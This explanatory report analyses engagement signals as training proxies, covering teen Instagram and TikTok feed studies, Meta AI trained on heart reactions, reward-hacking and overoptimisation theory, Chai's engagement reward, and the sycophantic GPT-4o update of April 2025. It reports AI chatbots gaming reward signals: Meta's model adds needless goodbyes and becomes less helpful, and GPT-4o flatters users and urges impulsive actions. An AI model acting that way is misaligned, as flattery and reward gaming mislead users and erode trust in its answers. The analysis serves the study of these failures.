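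### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Researchers at Meta, Instagram's owner, found a similar pattern among teenagers who didn't necessarily have a diagnosis. Reuters obtained their internal report and described it in an October 2025 article, which Deccan Chronicle published as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The researchers grouped them by their answers and examined by hand a sample of what each group had seen over three months.

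| Share of what teenagers saw | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder-adjacent posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All potentially sensitive posts | 27% | 13.6% |

Posts counted as eating-disorder-adjacent if they prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The broader category also covered subjects such as risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. Instagram's rules allowed the posts, although Meta's advisers had supported limiting how many of them teenagers see.

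The researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the posts out. The direction is even harder to establish because they grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram. If the posts made some teenagers feel worse about their bodies, that effect would have put them in the first group.

Jenny Radesky, a University of Michigan pediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. This makes it less likely that searching explains the whole gap, but people can also shape a feed by following accounts or liking posts. The published figures don't separate the effects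 of searching, following and liking, or include viewing times, so they provide stronger support for the Melbourne finding about what vulnerable people receive than for its explanation.

Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch posts that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, which helps explain how the pattern could persist. A ranker can learn that certain posts hold a teenager's attention without recognising their subject, but the company can't easily check who is getting too much of a subject that its tools don't recognise. Meta had only recently begun to build a tool for that purpose. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram.

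### Sought out, or inferred from lingering?

These results have two possible explanations. Vulnerable users may have sought out the videos by searching, following accounts or liking similar posts, or the ranker may have treated lingering on videos they hadn't asked for as a sign of interest. Both can also happen to the same person, for example when someone lingers on a video, the ranker shows them more like it, and they then open the accounts that posted those videos.

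Some evidence suggests that users choose these videos deliberately. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) linked greater engagement with such videos to more recommendations of similar ones. The 2026 review describes a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos. But exposure bias could produce the same associations if the ranker had promoted such videos early. The analysis of the undergraduates also did not separate differences between people from changes within each person.

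The evidence that the videos do harm is strongest for short-term effects. In experiments, young women who viewed appearance, dieting or pro-anorexia videos of the kind TikTok recommends reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem afterwards. Nobody has shown that months of ordinary use make an eating disorder worse. A study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image in either direction, but it was too small to detect changes within individuals reliably, and it measured use of the app rather than what the girls saw.

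The explanations do make different predictions, which the next table sets out.

| Evidence | If users sought the videos | If the ranker inferred interest from lingering |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events in the log | Searches, follows or likes come before the rise in deliveries | Long views of unrequested videos come before it |
| A feed that ignores watch time, given to a random group | Deliveries barely change | Deliveries fall sharply |
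| A new account that lingers on the subject and does nothing else | Few further videos on the subject | Many further videos on the subject |

A mixture would give results in between. The log is the easiest of the three to obtain, because data that users donate can include each video's start time, as University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes. The gap between one start and the next gives a rough viewing time. The Melbourne team has also recruited people for a six-month study of how exposure to appearance videos relates to body dissatisfaction and symptoms, as described in NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*. Following the same people over time will help establish what came first, but a worsening illness could still cause both longer viewing and worse symptoms.

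A randomised experiment would deal with that problem, and TikTok has already run something close to one. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which showed that the company had withheld design changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't show what the changes would have prevented, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much of the repetition came from the ranking, particularly among users who had never searched for the subject.

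None of these tests would show that viewers approve of the videos. To find out, researchers could ask people whether they want to see individual videos, as Milli and colleagues did with posts on Twitter, and include people who had searched for such videos. Some would say yes, but an illness can affect that answer as well as the viewing. A patient who wants more dieting videos today may not want them on reflection, so her answer a month later, or during recovery, would be better evidence.

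### The European Commission's preliminary finding

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission wrote that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the For You feed recommends. It found that this can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults, when the content involves sadness, isolation or body image.

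According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when a user repeatedly watches or likes potentially triggering videos, such as ones about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. The Commission had already issued a preliminary finding in February about TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay. Officials told reporters that the November case was different because it concerned the recommendation system itself, and that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

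Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that EU law requires platforms to assess how their recommenders may lead users from a first video to a harmful sequence, and whether their safeguards interrupt it. This duty applies even if the user searched for the first video, so the Commission doesn't have to settle whether the user or the ranker started the process.

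TikTok had recognised the risk in its 2025 assessment, calling it Concentrated Content. The company acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect well-being even when every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is dispersion, or avoiding a run of similar videos on certain themes. But TikTok supported its claim to have reduced the risk partly with figures on removed videos. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The assessment also contains little information about what users received after a first viewing.

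A system that scores each video by the chance that someone will watch it has trouble accounting for repetition. The fortieth video on a theme can have the same predicted watch rate as the first, and so the same score, even if the first did no harm. Officials said they deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the damage came from seeing so many of them. Dispersion adds a penalty for repetition that the predicted watch rate does not include.

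The findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and it has rejected them as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Its investigators had internal documents and data that academic researchers lack, and they analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. But they are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't check the results. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the findings closely match two Amnesty International studies, in which the feed drew children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty campaigns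 for changes to such feeds, but it reached its conclusions independently of the Commission.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. Switching from watch time to likes wouldn't be enough, because although likes are explicit, the Commission's own example includes a user who likes triggering videos. Martin also reports that the investigation inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The law would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform might meet that requirement by adding survey answers to its formula with a very small weight, even if watch time still determined nearly everything a child saw.

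## Meta AI's heart reactions: how training on them produced needless goodbyes

A heart under a chatbot's reply doesn't show what the user liked, which could be the reply, the whole conversation or the chatbot's manner. It still seems harder to misread than a long view or an angry face, because the user chose to leave it and it is almost certainly friendly. When Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more hearts, it received more of them but also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

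### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta AI has enough traffic for the researchers to collect 100,000 hearts.

To check the link with satisfaction, the researchers compared what people did on their first day with whether they were still using the chatbot in the second week. When the share of replies a user gave hearts to was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already likes a chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to come back, so the comparison doesn't show that replies that earn hearts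 bring people back. Even if they did, the Meta chatbot trained most heavily to earn hearts raised the share of messages with hearts only from 0.1% to 0.128%, which by the same calculation would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

The classifier took as input up to ten earlier turns of a conversation, the user's latest message and the reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would receive a heart. Replies with hearts made up a tenth of its million training examples, 100 times their real share, so its estimates were too high. That matters little for training a chatbot, which depends mainly on which replies score higher. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the classifier rated a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time.

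The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot from the same starting model. In each round, a version generated four replies to a prompt and was trained on the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to limit how far it drifted from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. On the prompts for hearts, neither of the other rewards seems to have directly penalized a needless goodbye.

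### More hearts, less help

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the heart results from live use with the researchers' measurements of the replies.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
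| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so increases of 9.7% and 28% correspond to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The researchers' 95% range for the moderate version's 9.7% increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%. They also treated every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts and may habitually leave hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% increase is big enough to remain distinguishable from zero despite this, but the 9.7% increase may not be.

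Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. A gap of 0.25 points between two replies means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%.

The drop is relative to a baseline trained only on helpfulness and safety. The other two versions were trained partly on hearts, so they may have improved less than the baseline rather than become less helpful than they were before training.

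### Why goodbyes scored well

The researchers read replies that had received hearts and found that many ended a conversation happily. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. A user who has got what they came for says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart on the goodbye before closing the app, even if they are grateful for an earlier reply.

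Some invented numbers show how this could happen even if goodbyes had no effect on hearts. Suppose a tenth of all replies come as a satisfied user is finishing, and users leave hearts on 0.28% of these and 0.08% of the rest, whatever the reply contains. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta. If 60% of goodbyes come at these happy endings, the heart rate for goodbyes is

0.6 × 0.28% + 0.4 × 0.08% = 0.2%

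or twice the average. A chatbot that added goodbyes in the middle of other conversations would gain nothing, because those conversations would still draw hearts at 0.08%.

Since the classifier could read the earlier conversation, it had some chance of telling real endings from false ones. Needless goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear, perhaps because such messages gave the classifier little information. One user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. In another conversation, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues list this reply as an example from the moderate version, although they report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive one.

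That reply didn't contain the word "bye", so the percentages in the table miss some farewells. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline, which fits a general tendency to close conversations.

Even so, goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If each additional reply containing "bye" had been twice as likely to earn a heart, the rise in such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased total hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while the length of its replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where warmth may be much of what users want, so some of the increase may well reflect approval. The goodbyes are useful mainly because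 they are easy to recognise as a mistake, whereas an unwanted change in tone can't be found by counting a word.

Han and colleagues knew that a user's feedback may concern an earlier part of the conversation. To test whether a model could learn from unpaired replies, they took a public set of paired replies that people had compared, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, which is good evidence that a model can learn this way. But the people who compared the replies were judging the replies themselves, so the test couldn't show what happens when a label is a thank-you for the whole conversation.

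### Refusals and facts

Users rarely give a chatbot a heart for refusing a request, even when the refusal is right. The classifier therefore gave low scores to many valid refusals. The researchers tried to remove the misleading examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations were somewhat more common in both heart-trained versions than in the baseline. They didn't increase with the weight on hearts, however, so the difference may partly be chance.

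Filtering is difficult here because the labels correctly record that users left no heart. To correct the score, Meta would need to know which refusals deserved approval.

The classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Users gave some hearts to answers they believed were correct, but a user who doesn't know the facts can give a heart to a confident false answer as easily as to a true one. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart score was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

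### An accurate forecast of hearts

The heart score predicted users' heart reactions very well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tested those versions on users. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so this result alone couldn't show whether the score would still be accurate for a chatbot that had been.

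The heart score correctly predicted the direction of the change. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and users' hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both forecasts were higher than the actual increases, but within the researchers' margins of error.

But the correlation of 0.95 measures only how well the score predicts hearts. As with predictions of watching, even perfect predictions of hearts couldn't show whether users approved, because a heart can mean "this answer helped me", "you're sweet" or "bye".

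Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block new versions that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. They warn that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. Their recommendation is sensible, since the score can detect a chatbot that has become cold or rude. But the aggressive version would have passed a check based on hearts more easily than the other two.

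### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves one reward and worsens the other. Meta's chatbots fit the definition if J₁ is the heart score and J₂ is helpfulness. Moving from the baseline to the aggressive version raises the heart score from 0.0221 to 0.0293 and lowers helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28.

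The definition is symmetrical, so the same numbers also make helpfulness hackable with respect to hearts. It doesn't determine which is the proxy and which is the real goal. Meta measured helpfulness with a model that predicted annotators' choices, so helpfulness is also a proxy for approval, which the experiment didn't measure directly.

A reward can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and bedroom, its reward is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms earns it more points than another, that set is worth at least as much to the owner. If it earns a point only for the attic, its reward is hackable, because it will prefer cleaning just the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much to the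 owner.

There are no such safe cases once policies can mix behaviours at random. Suppose two reward functions both rank policy A first, B second and C last.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, on a coin toss | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks B above the coin toss, while the true reward ranks it below. To avoid every such disagreement, both functions would have to place B at exactly the same fraction of the way from A to C. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

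Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, including ones that work well in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The proxy and the true reward may disagree only about policies that training would never find.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how engineers choose proxies. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic on a highway. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while everyone drives normally. But when the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving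 cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them never got onto it.

Under this definition, hearts qualify as a proxy for helpfulness, because Han and colleagues found that the two generally went together. Meta's lower helpfulness scores would therefore count as hacking if the baseline is taken as the base policy. If the base policy is instead the model from which all three versions started, it is unknown whether they would count, because the researchers don't give that model's score. Hearts were negatively correlated with safety from the beginning, so they were never a reasonable proxy for it, and any loss of safety would be an ordinary conflict between two goals.

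### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds, three of which help explain Meta's results.

Regressional failure occurs when a measure equals the goal plus noise. Choosing whatever scores highest then also selects for lucky noise. If both parts follow a bell curve and are independent, a reply that scores s points above average is on average better by

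s × Var(goal) / [ Var(goal) + Var(noise) ]

If half the variation in the score is noise, a reply scoring 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better. Choosing a higher-scoring reply still helps, but by less than the score suggests. Hearts also depend on things other than approval of the reply, such as the user's mood or habit of leaving them, and these add this kind of noise.

Causal failure occurs when changing the measure, or something associated with it, doesn't change the goal. In the invented example, a satisfied user's departure caused both the goodbye and the heart. The chatbot could write a goodbye, but that couldn't make a user leave satisfied, so the association between goodbyes and hearts in old conversations was useless as a guide to what to write.

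In an extremal failure, optimisation pushes the system into situations where the old relationship between a measure and what it tracks no longer holds. A wind gauge that may be accurate on every normal day but reads too low in a hurricane fails in this way. Conversations in which a chatbot says goodbye four times to someone typing gibberish must have been rare in the training data, so the classifier had to extrapolate from ordinary farewells, and it did so badly.

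Adversarial failure requires someone with different goals to exploit the measure. Users who wanted an unsafe answer and gave no heart to a refusal had different goals from Meta, but there is no evidence that they were trying to influence its training, or that the chatbot was deceiving the classifier. Repeatedly choosing the best of four replies is enough to make goodbyes more common.

### Overoptimisation curves

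Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured how the score on a true objective changes as a policy optimises a flawed reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

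At first both scores rose. With further optimisation the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. When the policy writes n replies and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

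The researchers attribute the coefficient α partly to regressional failure, which makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β, which eventually turns the curve down, mostly to extremal failure. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The next table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
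|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing among 60,000 replies is hardly better than choosing among four. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data raised the peak.

Meta's three results don't follow such a curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the labels came from the gold model, while at Meta they came from users' hearts. Hearts were still increasing at the highest weight, so by that measure Meta hadn't reached the peak. Helpfulness was lower at both weights than at zero, so it showed no initial rise. Approval might have risen and then fallen, but nobody measured it.

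Gao and colleagues study only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. They say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out a second mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want, which can also cause overoptimisation. The needless goodbyes involve both. Few users would leave a heart on the fourth goodbye in a row, so the classifier was wrong to predict one. Where users did leave hearts on a warm but wrong answer, the classifier predicted the hearts correctly, and the mistake was treating them as approval.

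### What researchers have learned since

A natural response to overoptimisation is to collect fresh labels from the newly trained policy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports later work that also found slower overoptimisation and diminishing gains. At Meta, a second round of hearts would probably have exposed many of the needless goodbyes, because users would have ignored them, but it wouldn't have exposed errors that users didn't notice.

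Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks making things worse. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted dependence on the amount of data. The returns are small, since increasing M 500-fold across this range raises √log M by only about 40%. The gold standard was again a reward model, so for a company in Meta's position, more comparisons would improve the prediction of hearts.

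The KL penalty that Meta used isn't a complete safeguard. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping training early. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under such a penalty while being no better than the original. The reward models they tested didn't appear to have heavy-tailed errors. Meta's classifier estimates a probability, which can't be wrong by more than 1, so this failure shouldn't arise if training uses the probability directly, but the goodbyes didn't require such extreme errors.

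*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that accuracy isn't enough. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the same gold model.

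During training with one mid-sized reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A writer trained with an untrained version of that judge, which was much less accurate, finished at 542. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a smaller check with a different gold model was inconclusive. But a test on fixed examples clearly can't show how a judge will perform on the new examples a writer produces in response to its verdicts. The gold model had learned from Reddit votes, so even the best-rated writer had succeeded only at scoring well on a model of upvotes.

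### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Two years before Meta's paper, Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had trained on a signal that counted against goodbyes. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply 1 if the user kept chatting afterwards and 0 if it was the last in the conversation. The last reply would therefore get a 0 even if the user said goodbye and left contented, whereas such a user would give Meta's chatbot a heart.

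The chatbot usually wrote four replies, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. This lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The researchers also trained a second model to predict whether a user would accept a reply without asking for a replacement, and a third to predict both outcomes together. Over 30 days, they compared all three with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
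|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had judged the three models by conversation length, it would have chosen the one that did least to bring people back. Conversation length and return visits both measure engagement, but a company that treats them as interchangeable can be wrong even by its own standards. The figures for return visits have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, small enough for the first model's lower result to be meaningful.

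Neither column shows whether users were glad they spent the time. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and come back when they find the replies captivating, but this may be true of compulsive users as well as happy ones.

Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. The researchers also trained reward models on these ratings. A model that predicted whether a reply would get three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. They took this to mean that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. But they again measured success by how long people kept talking, even for models trained on users' ratings.

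## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: thumbs-up ratings as a training signal

Meta compared three weights on its heart score in an experiment. OpenAI used a similar signal in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the default model for everyone using ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected them or expressed doubt. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, the model replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

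OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its main account of the episode, that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from that week.

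### How several rewards add up

OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of ideal replies and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. In the simplest version, a reply's total score is a weighted sum, like the score that orders posts in X's feed.

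The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, a user might ask about a weak business plan, and the model could answer candidly or with flattery. Training depends on which reply scores higher, so the table gives the candid reply's score minus the flattering reply's, using invented numbers.

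| Version of the model | Lead on the primary reward | Lead on the thumbs reward | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | +1.0 | – | +1.0 |
| Thumbs reward added | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Other changes only | +0.5 | – | +0.5 |
| Everything combined | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With either change alone, training still favours the candid reply, and someone testing that version would probably notice little wrong. With both, the flattering reply leads by only 0.1, but that is enough for training to make flattery more likely on similar prompts. OpenAI hasn't explained how the other changes weakened the primary signal, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.5 is an assumption. One possible mechanism is dilution. If the weights have to add up to one, any weight on thumbs ratings reduces the weight on the other signals.

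The ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user who can't see the flaws in their plan may be pleased with a reply that overlooks them. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Finding out whether people in general reward flattery requires studies of ratings.

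In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user can rate a response that encourages them to quit their job long before they find out whether quitting was a good idea.

### The case for launching

OpenAI then relied on user feedback again when deciding whether to release the model. Its review had four parts: automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on testing by staff, safety tests, and a small A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good. In the A/B test, which covers thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the users who got the new model seemed to like it.

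The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not its replies have improved. Similarly, the Meta chatbot trained most heavily on hearts earned the most hearts. The test could confirm that the training had worked without showing whether thumbs-ups were the right signal to train on.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, gives details that OpenAI had left out. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reports that engineers created many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, then A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The version that did best was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred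 its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking them had been controversial when the company began doing so in early 2023, because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to returning users because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful, which is again an argument from revealed preference. Return visits are somewhat better evidence than thumbs ratings, assuming OpenAI hadn't also trained the model on them, but people may come back for flattery as readily as for help.

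Choosing between candidates by A/B test is also a form of optimisation. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered, and the test users enjoyed flattery, the test would have tended to select a more flattering version even if nobody had used thumbs ratings in training. Meta's chatbots picked up their goodbyes in a similar way.

### "Slightly off"

Some of the staff who tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls vibe checks, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their impressions because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said that interpreting user feedback correctly was its responsibility.

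Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had identified the problem more precisely before the launch than its own account suggests.

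OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had no measure of it to weigh against the A/B results. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec already ruled out flattery and constant agreement. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the launch process didn't yet include that work. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

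After the launch, users on social media quickly noticed the fault and began deliberately prompting the model to give ridiculous answers. When one person jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe," it said the idea had potential. These were OpenAI's most vocal users, and their complaints don't show what a typical user thought. Neither of OpenAI's explanations of the incident gives the ratings from that weekend, so ordinary users may have kept rating the update well while others ridiculed it.

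### How much did the thumbs contribute?

OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more firmly that staff had traced the problem to the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked. Their account could reflect internal findings that OpenAI never released, or it could simplify the same assessment.

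The new thumbs reward was probably not the whole cause. The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

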